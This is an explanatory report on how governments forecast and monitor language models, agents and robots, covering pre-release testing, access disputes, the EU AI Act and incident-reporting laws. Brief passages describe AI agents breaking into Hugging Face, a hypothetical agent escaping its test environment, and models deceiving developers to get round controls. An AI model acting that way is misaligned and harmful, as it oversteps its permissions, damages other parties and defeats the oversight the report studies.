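# Forecasting language models, AI agents and embodied robots so that governments can act before harm appears

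## Why governments try to look ahead, and what they look at

Anticipatory governance means preparing for a technology's effects, and steering them, while intervention is still cheap and effective. For artificial intelligence (AI), this includes following what the newest systems can do, estimating what later ones will do, studying harms that have not happened yet, and deciding when an estimate is good enough to act on. Governments do this because if they wait until a technology's effects are no longer in dispute, firms and households have often built so much around it that changing course is slow and expensive.

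David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* describes what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A government can easily change a technology while it is young, but cannot yet tell what needs changing, because the effects appear only with wide use. By the time the effects are visible, the technology is entrenched. In 1900, for example, legislators could have set almost any rule for cars but had no way of knowing about smog or suburban sprawl. By 1970 they knew about both, but cities had been built around driving.

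Controlling a risk also takes more than knowing about it. A law review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, divides the capacity for control into technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. A ministry with no legal power to act on an early warning gains little from it.

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the dilemma may be most apparent in AI. It also describes the "pacing problem", in which laws take years to pass while the technology keeps changing. Recent events support this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the US research organisation RAND, notes that four leading laboratories each released a major new model between 17 November and 11 December 2025. (Language models drafted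 most of the review's prose, and its human authors checked it.) The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence for governments, was first published in January 2025 and needed two interim updates before its second edition in February 2026.

AI also changes the dilemma somewhat. A developer or a government institute can test a model before release and learn something about what it can do, but much less about what people will do with it. Governments can also lose control within hours. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, no authority can recall the copies.

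Collingridge's own answer relied on reversible decisions, flexible designs, and development in steps small enough to limit the damage from mistakes, rather than on better prediction. Later writers have mostly passed over this. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that researchers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma considerably more than they engage with his work. The omission matters because a government that can easily reverse a decision can act on a less accurate forecast.

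### From technology assessment to anticipatory governance

The older practice is technology assessment, in which experts study a technology's likely consequences and report to policymakers. The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment for this purpose from 1972 to 1995. Such a report is delivered once, and some scholars came to think that assessment should continue throughout the research, while scientists could still change direction.

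The US National Nanotechnology Initiative put roughly $25 million over ten years into two centres for the study of nanotechnology in society, at Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara. According to *The Pumpkin or the Tiger?*, a historical article on anticipating new technologies, the initiative endorsed using scenarios to provoke thought among scientists and inform public debate, rather than predicting where the field would stand in 20 or 50 years.

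The best-known definition of the approach comes from David Guston, who directed the Arizona centre. His *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) describes it as a capacity spread through society to "manage emerging knowledge-based technologies while such management is still possible". He divides it into foresight, public engagement and integration. In practice, integration means that social scientists work with natural scientists during the research.

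The term also comes from national security. In the late 1990s Leon Fuerth, national security adviser to US Vice President Al Gore, began collecting examples of threats that armies could not meet, such as new pandemic diseases and networked terrorism. His *Foresight and anticipatory governance* (2009) described a system with four parts: a source of foresight, a network that carries foresight into policy, feedback on how policies perform, and an institutional culture receptive to foresight. Fuerth found the link to policy missing. The US National Intelligence Council had published long-range studies for years, some drawing on hundreds of scholars, but he saw little sign that they had affected the thinking of officials in the executive branch. His later proposals were accordingly modest. *Anticipatory Governance*, a page from his Forward Engagement project, describes workshops in 2011 at which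 officials and outside experts tested designs that had to cost very little and work within the president's existing powers.

Guston's version belongs to a whole society, laboratories and citizens included. Fuerth's is machinery inside a government. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich democracies, has used both. The OECD's *Foresight and anticipatory governance* (2021) follows Fuerth's line and defines the term as strategic foresight embedded throughout the machinery of government. The OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024), which science ministers welcomed that year, is broader and has five elements:

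- Guiding values. Governments settle which values a technology should serve and build them into research agendas, design and regulation.
- Strategic intelligence. Officials scan for weak signals, judge whether a technology is ripe for intervention, and then appraise its risks and possible futures with a wider circle of experts and citizens.
- Stakeholder engagement. Policymakers bring in affected groups early, and take care that loud vested interests do not dominate.
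- Agile regulation. Regulators revise rules in cycles, let firms test products under supervision (a "regulatory sandbox"), and use standards and codes of conduct beside the law.
- International co-operation. Countries work towards common evidence, principles and technical standards, since the technologies cross borders.

Forecasting and much of the monitoring that feeds it belong to strategic intelligence. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Steering AI's Future*, apply the five elements to AI and give as an example the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which uses machine learning to find and classify AI incidents in the world's press. They concede that press reports probably give an incomplete and unrepresentative picture. Dangers that have not yet produced a newsworthy event are hard to find in such reports, which seriously limits their use for early warning.

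Good intelligence may not be what governments lack most. Ojanen and colleagues asked 29 European specialists about AI policy in two rounds in mid-2024. The panel agreed that whether a law stays useful as AI changes will depend more on implementation and enforcement than on its technical detail or scope, which fits Fuerth's experience. Only two of the 22 respondents in the first round and one of the 19 in the second came from industry, so the finding mainly reflects the views of people in universities, think tanks and public bodies.

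### Forecast and foresight

A forecast gives a probability or a range for a future event or quantity, along with a date, so that someone can score it later. An invented example is a 70% probability that "by the end of 2028 an AI system will complete, without help, half of a published set of programming tasks that each take a skilled person a week." A single forecast proves little, since events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. But if a forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred events and only forty happen, officials know that the forecaster is overconfident and can discount the next figure.

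Foresight is the structured exploration of several possible futures, usually without probabilities. An interior ministry might consider one future in which anyone can run convincing telephone fraud in every language for a few cents a call, and another in which banks' defences improve just as fast. It would then ask which of its present plans would work in both. Perset and colleagues quote the OECD's description of the aim, which is to "broaden and reframe the range of plausible developments" and not to predict the future correctly. *Anticipation in the biosciences and the human right to science* traces this preference to the founders of future studies, the field that Ossip Flechtheim began. They cared less about forecasting than about adjusting course towards a desirable future.

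Official documents often blur the distinction between forecasting and foresight. Perset and colleagues include trend extrapolation and expert surveys that produce timelines among the methods of foresight. Fuerth also lists forecasting as one of foresight's tools. A chapter's heading is therefore a poor guide to which of the two it contains, and it is safer to check whether a statement gives a date and a probability.

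Scenarios and forecasts are both useful. Nobody can write a checkable question about a development they haven't imagined, and a good scenario exercise can at least bring such developments to mind. But a scenario without a probability cannot turn out wrong, so no one can learn from it how far to trust the people who made it. Forecasts do allow that learning, on the questions they can cover. People disagree about how much of AI's future forecasts can cover, and some critics think AI's effects are too unpredictable to base regulation on.

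### Capability, use and effect

People who seem to disagree about AI's future are sometimes predicting different things. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. *Capability existence* begins when a system can first do something, probably inside the company that built it. *Operational deployment* comes when widely used products or ways of working include the capability. The *onset of societal transformation* comes when productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states begin to change measurably and on a large scale.

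The capability to find and exploit software flaws, for example, exists when an unreleased model does this in a laboratory. It has been deployed when security firms and criminals use it every day. Its effect on society appears in the number of successful break-ins or the price of insurance against them.

The gaps between stages can be long. In US manufacturing, productivity rose across whole sectors only two to four decades after factories began adopting electricity. Sarma and colleagues warn against expecting the same of AI, since software spreads through existing networks, and note that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, reached 100 million users within two months. That figure shows how quickly a product can reach people, but not how long firms take to reorganise around it, which accounted for most of the delay with electricity. A computer scientist who expects artificial general intelligence (roughly,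 AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

Harm can occur before the later stages, since one copy of a dangerous model in the wrong hands may be enough. Sarma and colleagues would therefore tie safety and security measures to capability, while labour and education policy can follow observed economic change. Capability is also the hardest stage to observe from outside. A test can show that a model performs a narrow task, but laboratory tests may be unable to measure the broad, real-world abilities that worry governments most. Some frameworks therefore use inputs instead, such as the amount of computation used in training. Officials can often observe inputs more easily, but the same input can yield different capabilities, and a fixed threshold gives developers an incentive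 to stay just below it.

The stage a government chooses also determines how much warning it needs. Suppose a law takes three years to draft, pass and bring into force, and a new capability goes from the laboratory to general release in six months. To have the law in force on release day, the government has to start work on it two and a half years before the capability exists. In exercises RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined artificial general intelligence and how much lead time they thought they had.

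### The kinds of system

Critics of anticipatory governance complained that nanotechnology was too vague a category to govern in advance, and "AI" is likewise too vague a category to forecast. Four kinds of system matter here, and they differ mainly in their inputs and outputs.

A language model takes in text and produces text. Its developer trains it to predict the next word, or part of a word, across a very large body of writing. This training adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters. Further training on worked examples, human ratings and problems with checkable answers makes the model follow instructions, answer questions and write computer code. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. When someone uses a language model as a plain chatbot, it produces only text, and a person decides what to do with that text.

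Multimodal models take in or produce data other than text, such as images, sound or video. A common method converts pictures or audio into sequences of numbers that the network can process alongside words. The model can then explain a photograph of a wiring fault or answer a spoken question aloud. Fluent synthetic speech and video create additional risks, such as impersonation.

An AI agent pursues a task over many steps by using tools, with little human direction. It usually works in a loop. The model reads the goal and the situation so far, then writes a command, such as a web search or an instruction to edit a file. Ordinary software carries out the command and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. A person may see nothing until the end. Outsiders can easily misjudge how much an agent does by itself. Early in 2026, a social network called Moltbook drew wide attention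 for its million or so AI agents. Sarma and colleagues recount that security researchers then found that humans had directed much of the activity.

Embodied AI, which Chinese policy calls embodied intelligence, senses and acts in the physical world through a machine. It takes input from cameras and other sensors and outputs a stream of commands to motors. Examples include humanoid robots, self-driving vehicles and warehouse arms that can handle unfamiliar objects. The term does not cover a factory robot that repeats one programmed movement.

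The same trained network can be the basis for language models, multimodal models, agents and robots. Training a language model on images as well makes it multimodal, and connecting it to tools and running it in a loop makes it an agent. To control a robot, engineers can train the network further on recordings of robot movements until it produces motor commands much as it produces words. Alternatively, they can have the general model plan the steps ("open the drawer, then take out the cup") and use a smaller, faster controller to move the joints.

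Progress in the shared network can therefore show up in several products at once, sometimes magnified. Suppose an agent must get 100 steps in a row right and cannot repair its errors. If the model gets each step right 99% of the time, the agent completes the task in about 37% of attempts (0.99 to the power of 100). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds in about 90%. A user who asks the same model single questions would barely notice the difference. Real agents can catch some of their own mistakes, so their success depends less steeply on the accuracy of each step, but the same effect explains how an agent can go from useless to useful after what looks like a small improvement in a chatbot.

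An agent also depends on its tools, its permissions and the quality of the software around it, which do not carry over from the language model. Safety training may not carry over either. A model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may not recognise the same request when it arrives in pieces over a long task, so testing the chatbot is no substitute for testing the agent. Robots gain the least automatically from better language models. A better model may improve a robot's plan for clearing a table, but text contains very little of the information about grip and force that the robot needs to move the objects. Engineers have to collect that information from moving machines, and training on more text cannot remove the limits set by motors, batteries and fingers.

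## Choosing the question: which decision the forecast is for

Once officials know which kind of system they mean, they can work out what they need to know about it by starting from the decision they have to make. A finance ministry setting the budget of a testing institute needs to know how many new models will come out next year and how long each round of tests will take. A trade ministry drafting an export rule on advanced chips needs to estimate how long a laboratory without those chips would take to match one that has them. Officials drafting a law have to forecast the systems people will be using when it comes into force, perhaps three years later. The managers of a test programme look only a few months ahead, to the next dangerous ability they should have a test for.

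Before commissioning a forecast, a ministry can write down what it would do if the answer were 10% and what it would do if it were 60%. If it would do the same thing either way, it doesn't need the forecast.

### Making a vague question answerable

A minister might ask, "Will AI agents be dangerous by 2028?" Two forecasters could answer 5% and 95% while expecting the same events, because one takes "dangerous" to mean shutting down a power grid and the other takes it to mean deleting a customer's files.

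Suppose the minister must decide in June 2027 whether to pay for emergency cybersecurity teams for hospitals and water utilities, and recruiting the teams takes six months. The teams could start work at the beginning of 2028, so the forecast should cover attacks from then on. An invented question that fits this decision is: "During 2028, will AI agents working without step-by-step human direction carry out at least three intrusions in the European Union that each interrupt services at a hospital or water utility for 24 hours or more, according to reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency publishes by 30 June 2029?" The question specifies an indicator (the number of such intrusions), a threshold (three), a period (2028) and the source that settles the answer (the agency's reports).

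The drafters still need a rule for attacks in which a person chose the target and an agent did the rest, and another for the case in which the agency publishes nothing on the subject. If publishing nothing counts as "no", a forecaster who is sure the attacks will happen may still answer 30%, because victims hide attacks and investigators often can't tell whether a person or an agent carried them out.

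The minister can use the probability in June 2027, but the 2029 reports can only be used to score the forecaster. To get evidence before the decision, the ministry can add a question about capability that settles by April 2027, such as how well agents will do on a fixed set of simulated attacks.

The source of a forecast can change what its number means. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts about a scenario of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. According to a comment under the forum post *introducing leap the longitudinal expert ai panel*, the institute first reported the result as the probability of that scenario, then corrected the description. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panel members would say the rapid scenario came closest to the truth. An expert who was certain of moderate progress could give the same answer if they expected about a quarter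 of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

A threshold can be just as ambiguous. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should rethink plans that assume slow progress if AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites an estimate by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that over 90% of its AI research work is at or above the level at which "AI collaborates". That level is two steps below full autonomy on a six-level scale, so officials can't tell from the figure how much of the work AI does largely by itself. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday, which makes the agents' share of effort about 85%. A government that had adopted the 50% threshold without choosing a measure would now be arguing about whether AI had crossed it.

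Precise questions can be too narrow, though. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasting websites, because they need criteria anyone can check, ask about something narrower and usually easier to achieve than what most people mean by artificial general intelligence. This probably makes the forecast dates earlier. A ministry can partly address the problem by asking several narrow questions about the same worry and checking whether the answers move together.

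### How definitions change survey dates

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 and asked different groups two very similar questions. One group of 1,714 estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another group of 774 estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. The instructions for both questions were to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for every task and by 2116 for every occupation.

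Occupations consist largely of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, or nearly every job. Most of the 69-year difference therefore seems to come from how Grace and colleagues asked the questions, though they don't know which feature of the questions caused it. Respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons and other particular jobs before the question about all occupations, which may have made them more cautious. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have thought of occupations as involving more physical work, or have estimated when employers would adopt the machines despite being told not to.

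The gap appears in more than one round of the survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 round, in which the forecast was about 45 years for every task and 122 years for full automation of labour. In the latest round, with answers from December 2024, the dates were 2042 for every task and 2098 for full automation of labour, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

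The form of the answer also affects the forecast. In the 2023 survey, half the respondents named the year by which they would give the every-task milestone a 50% chance, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their combined answers implied a 50% chance in 34 years. Grace and colleagues had no evidence that either format was more accurate, so they weighted the two equally. Analysts then have to fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. Both steps require judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

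With a looser definition, some researchers put the date in the past. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes a poll of 103 researchers in October 2026 that defined artificial general intelligence as AI that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of these researchers, 22.3% thought it already existed. The sample is small and differs from the larger survey's, so the comparison is rough.

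An official who quotes "2047" without its definition therefore tells people very little. Changes between survey rounds are more informative when the wording stays the same. The every-task date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 2023 survey drew on more conferences, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion. Neither date is much use for setting a retraining budget. The labour ministry would do better to ask what share of working hours in named occupations employers will have handed to AI by the end of the budget period.

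### Asking what a decision would change

Sarma and colleagues report that officials have long underused forecasts, partly because most forecasts don't show how a decision would affect the outcome. A minister considering a licensing rule might learn that the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack in 2028 is 20%, but still not know whether the rule would halve that chance or leave it unchanged.

For a conditional question, forecasters estimate the chance of an attack if the rule is in force by a given date and the chance if it isn't. If the estimates are 12% and 20%, the minister can weigh a difference of eight percentage points against the cost of the rule. The rule would be much harder to defend if they were 19% and 20%. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to apply the same method to investment and diplomacy, estimating how AI's capabilities would develop under each option.

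A study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland did something similar with 272 experts. According to GlobeNewswire's press release *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if no further action is taken. With "pragmatic mitigations", meaning reasonable and cost-effective measures, only five stayed above 10%. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the forecasts ran to 2030 and that all 24 risks stayed above 5% even with these measures.

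A minister can't tell from this which measure to adopt, because the experts judged the measures as a bundle. "Catastrophe" was also defined broadly, as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, so a sufficiently expensive cyberattack that killed nobody would qualify. People who rate the same risk with and without precautions may also feel they should give a lower number for the case with precautions. The fall from 18 to five shows that experts expect precautions to help, but it is weak evidence of how much they would help.

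Conditional forecasts are also easy to misread, because governments tend to act when things look bad. Suppose that calm and threatening futures are equally likely, and that the chance of an attack without a new rule is 10% in a calm future and 40% in a threatening one. The rule would cut either figure by a quarter, and parliament passes it in 10% of calm futures and 90% of threatening ones. A forecaster who knew all these probabilities would give a 28% chance of an attack if the rule passes and 13% if it doesn't, so the rule would appear to double the risk even though it lowers the risk in both kinds of future.

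To avoid this, officials can tell forecasters to imagine that a coin toss decides whether the rule passes. But nobody can score such a forecast directly, because parliaments don't decide rules at random. Even with an ordinary conditional question, only one of the two conditions comes true, so the forecast for the other can't be scored.

### Lead time

Lead time is the time between a usable warning and when a government's response takes effect. If the lead time is L months and the quantity officials are watching doubles every D months, that quantity grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) over that time.

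One such quantity is the time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Sarma and colleagues cite a doubling time of roughly seven months since 2019 on research-like tasks. At that rate, the horizon doubles about 3.4 times during a response that takes 24 months, growing about 11 times. If the doubling time is four months, it doubles six times and grows 64 times. An agent that could handle two-hour tasks at the start would handle tasks of about 22 hours in the first case and 128 hours, more than three working weeks, in the second.

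Officials can also do the calculation backwards. Suppose they want a rule to take effect before agents can complete tasks of 160 hours, roughly a working month. Dividing 160 by the growth factor gives the time horizon at which they have to start work:

| Time the response takes | Start at, if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Start at, if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 15 hours | 2.5 hours |
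| 12 months | 49 hours | 20 hours |
| 6 months | 88 hours | 57 hours |

Uncertainty about the doubling time changes the starting point sixfold when a response takes two years, but only by about half when it takes six months. A ministry that can't find out the doubling time may therefore gain more by shortening its own procedures.

Starting at 2.5 hours also means acting on very little evidence about what month-long agents will do. Xavier (2026) discusses this "evidence dilemma" in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*. Early action may lock in weak or badly aimed measures, while delay may leave people exposed to harm. He recommends reviews on a fixed cycle, such as every three or six months. L should also include the wait for the next review. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows almost threefold between half-yearly reviews.

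The formula works only for a quantity that keeps doubling, so it doesn't suit a test score, which can't exceed 100%. The time horizon can keep doubling, but a 64-fold rise in it doesn't mean a 64-fold rise in danger. Harm may hardly change until agents can carry out every step of a particular attack, and then rise abruptly.

Doublings could also come faster if AI speeds up AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, compared with seconds in 2023. Sarma and colleagues caution that developers may need the extra automation just to keep up the present pace. Some abilities don't improve smoothly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models became sharply better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step, and a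 government watching the earlier trend would have had no warning of this.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted systems largely by their intended use and placed strict duties on uses such as hiring and credit scoring. This fitted the EU's preference for what Ojanen and colleagues describe as technology neutrality, which means regulating uses and effects rather than particular technologies, so that the law stays relevant as technology changes. But a general-purpose model has no single intended use. The European Parliament and the member states were still working on the text when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and they added duties for general-purpose models before the Act became law in August 2024. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

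That is more than five years after the proposal and 44 months after ChatGPT. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows about 78 times in 44 months. Measuring to the last date overstates the delay somewhat, because developers had legal duties a year before the Commission could enforce them and could prepare even earlier.

A law's lead time can also change after the law passes. In 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the package moves the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The earlier date is more than six and a half years after the Commission first proposed the Act.

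In 2021, the drafters could have used a forecast that answered a narrow question, such as "By the end of 2024, will a company offer the public a single AI model that customers use in at least five of the fields on this law's high-risk list?" The possibility was already visible, because OpenAI had been offering selected customers GPT-3, a language model that could do many kinds of writing task, since 2020. Even a 30% chance might have justified a few paragraphs on such models in the first draft. A forecast of when machines would match humans at everything would have been of little use to the drafters.

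## Getting the information: monitoring bodies, access and reporting duties

The drafters of the AI Act could have learned about GPT-3 from what OpenAI had published. Officials now also want to know about models that nobody outside the developer has used, and about accidents the developer would rather not disclose. How much they learn depends mainly on their access.

### Levels of access

Public sources are the cheapest. Developers publish technical reports with their models, researchers publish test scores, and officials can pay for a released model or download an open-weight one and test it themselves. But most of this information becomes available after a model's release, and developers choose which of their own test results to publish.

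Testing before release gives earlier warning. A developer lets a government institute use a near-final version of the model, usually over a secure connection. The institute's staff give it their own questions and tasks, try to get round its safeguards, and tell the developer what they found. They often need a version without the safeguards, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model knows the answer. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report of December 2026, says that British officials tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra without the public version's safeguards. Such tests show what the model can do, which may be far more than an ordinary customer can get it to do.

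The institute also needs questions that developers haven't seen, because a model can score well on a widely distributed test if it has already learned the answers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the US government's testing centre and kept private for this reason. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the centre's parent body, opened a testing platform in July 2026 that also uses exclusive data.

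Secret questions don't help if testers look only at the final answer. In La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story of November 2026, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an agent that books a flight. The agent may book the flight correctly but make a serious mistake in the process, and only someone who reads every step will notice.

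Company records contain those steps, along with internal test results and notes on incidents. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the testing organisation METR investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning, and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Nobody could have learned that by testing a released model. But records have gaps where the company's monitoring failed to capture something, and outsiders have to know what to ask for.

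An embedded evaluator works inside a company for an extended period, with access to its systems and staff. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to taking in outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at power plants, but these government employees have a legal right to be there, while embedded AI evaluators depend on the company's agreement. La Nación notes that AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. Unless the law provides otherwise, a ministry learns only what the evaluator's contract allows them to share.

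Suppose an agent escapes from its test environment in March, and the company fixes the fault and releases the model in June. Public sources may not mention the escape. An institute that tests the model in May would examine the already repaired version. An investigator with access to the logs could find the escape if monitoring recorded it. An embedded evaluator with free access to staff would probably hear about it the week it happened.

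### The United Kingdom

The UK set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023, and 10 other countries have since set up institutes, often with British help. In January 2026 a minister told MPs that AISI had tested more than 30 models by working closely with developers, and called this the best way to proceed (debate record in Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). But Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI can't compel a company to share a model.

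That became a practical problem on 24 September 2026, when Politico reported that the White House had asked leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Accounts differ on how firm the instruction was. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) calls it a request, while NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg story, describes a policy that required White House approval first. AISI regained access after 17 days. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said on 12 October that AISI had resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

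A 17-day gap hardly matters for following a trend. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by about 10% in that time. But an institute whose job is to check models before release can miss its only chance to check one. Google announced Argon on 30 September, in the middle of the gap.

The US government may not have caused all the access problems. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described the September episode as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Bloomberg had reported earlier that Anthropic didn't share the latest version of its Mythos model with AISI and gave the institute no explanation. When Bloomberg asked whether the restored access would last, Narayan was confident about the latest generation of models but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the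 permanence of any outcome".

AISI had access again by December, when it published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI said the institute had tested a pre-release version. But the findings came out two weeks after the model went on general sale, too late to warn the hospitals and companies that might have to defend themselves before it was released.

### The United States

The US testing body began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and it has had no permanent head since.

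CAISSI still does technical work, including the chemistry test with Scale AI. But it has stopped publishing reports on how safely particular systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to a White House office. The claim rests on those two people. Critics fear that political staff could tone down findings, while others expect the centre would gain attention and money from being closer to the president. Outsiders can more easily check that CAISSI has stopped publishing, and this probably matters more to other governments than the reporting line, because they have lost a source of test results.

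The White House also has a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, which covers their hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. On 3 August, the White House announced that the framework was final but did not disclose the document, the measures or a start date, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The text was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders can't tell what passing a test shows about a model if they don't know the test's contents and pass mark.

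Still, the US government has more leverage than its small testing budget suggests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies, and in September the White House interrupted another country's testing programme without a new law.

### The European Union and China

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act and has legal powers that AISI lacks. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will exceed 10^25 operations, which can be well before release. The Commission can demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU, the Office can test the model itself through the developer's interface or by other means, such as access to source code. A developer that refuses or supplies false information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual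 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts supports the Office. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can send a "qualified alert", which can lead to an investigation. This lets people outside the Commission start the process, although the panel needs some evidence first.

These powers are so new that there is little experience of how quickly they work. The procedure is also slower than engineers talking to each other directly, because the Commission has to consult a board of member states before the Office tests a model. When the Commission requests information, a developer's lawyers may answer only what it asked.

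China divides AI monitoring among several bodies. Since August 2023 the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, has required companies to file generative AI services that could influence public opinion and to carry out a security assessment. A 2024 technical standard tells companies to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Much of the bank covers forbidden content, such as material that threatens the political order, so a model could pass even if nobody has measured how well it finds software flaws.

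State-backed institutes study such abilities more directly, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to the industry ministry. Chinese regulators can delay the launch of a service they have doubts about, which gives them more power over domestic developers than AISI has over any developer. But the filing rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally, and foreign governments see little of what the regulators learn.

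### What smaller states can share

A country without leading developers or a testing institute can start with the International AI Safety Report. More than 100 experts review the evidence in it, and over 30 countries and international bodies nominated its advisers. A small ministry can use the report instead of reading and weighing the research itself. Because the report relies mostly on published work, the ministry can't use it to learn about a model still inside a laboratory.

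The OECD's incident monitor is quicker, but it finds only what newspapers report. The OECD has also drawn up a common format for incident reports, so that countries can recognise when they are describing the same kind of event. If Estonia and Chile each record one odd failure in a benefits system, each may consider it minor until reports in the shared format show that both systems used the same model.

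The international network of AI institutes, which first met in November 2024, includes Kenya and Singapore as well as the UK, the US and the EU. Its members have run joint tests in several languages, which is useful because safeguards that work in English may fail in Swahili. Members don't automatically get one another's access to unreleased models.

AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes already use it. A small state can run Inspect on an open-weight model for little more than the cost of computing. In late November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered other countries AISI's expertise, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. That expertise would help most with unreleased models, if developers let AISI share its findings.

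### Duties to report incidents

Testing finds problems that the tester thought to look for. Incident reports can reveal others, and several governments now require or request such reports.

| Rules | Who receives the report | Time allowed for a first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | AI Office | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
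| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| US federal practices of October 2026 | CAISSI and the National Security Agency | Voluntary |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, whether or not they sign the voluntary code of practice. Meta refused to sign. The code adds reporting deadlines, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

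How a reporting law defines an incident matters more than its deadlines. California's law covers stolen model weights (the trained parameters) and loss of control over a model, if either leads to death or injury. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Injury is not required when a model deceives its developer to get round controls, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. On a plain reading, an agent's break-in to another company's servers might not be reportable if nobody is hurt. After the Hugging Face attack, the British government was asked in a published parliamentary letter what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate.

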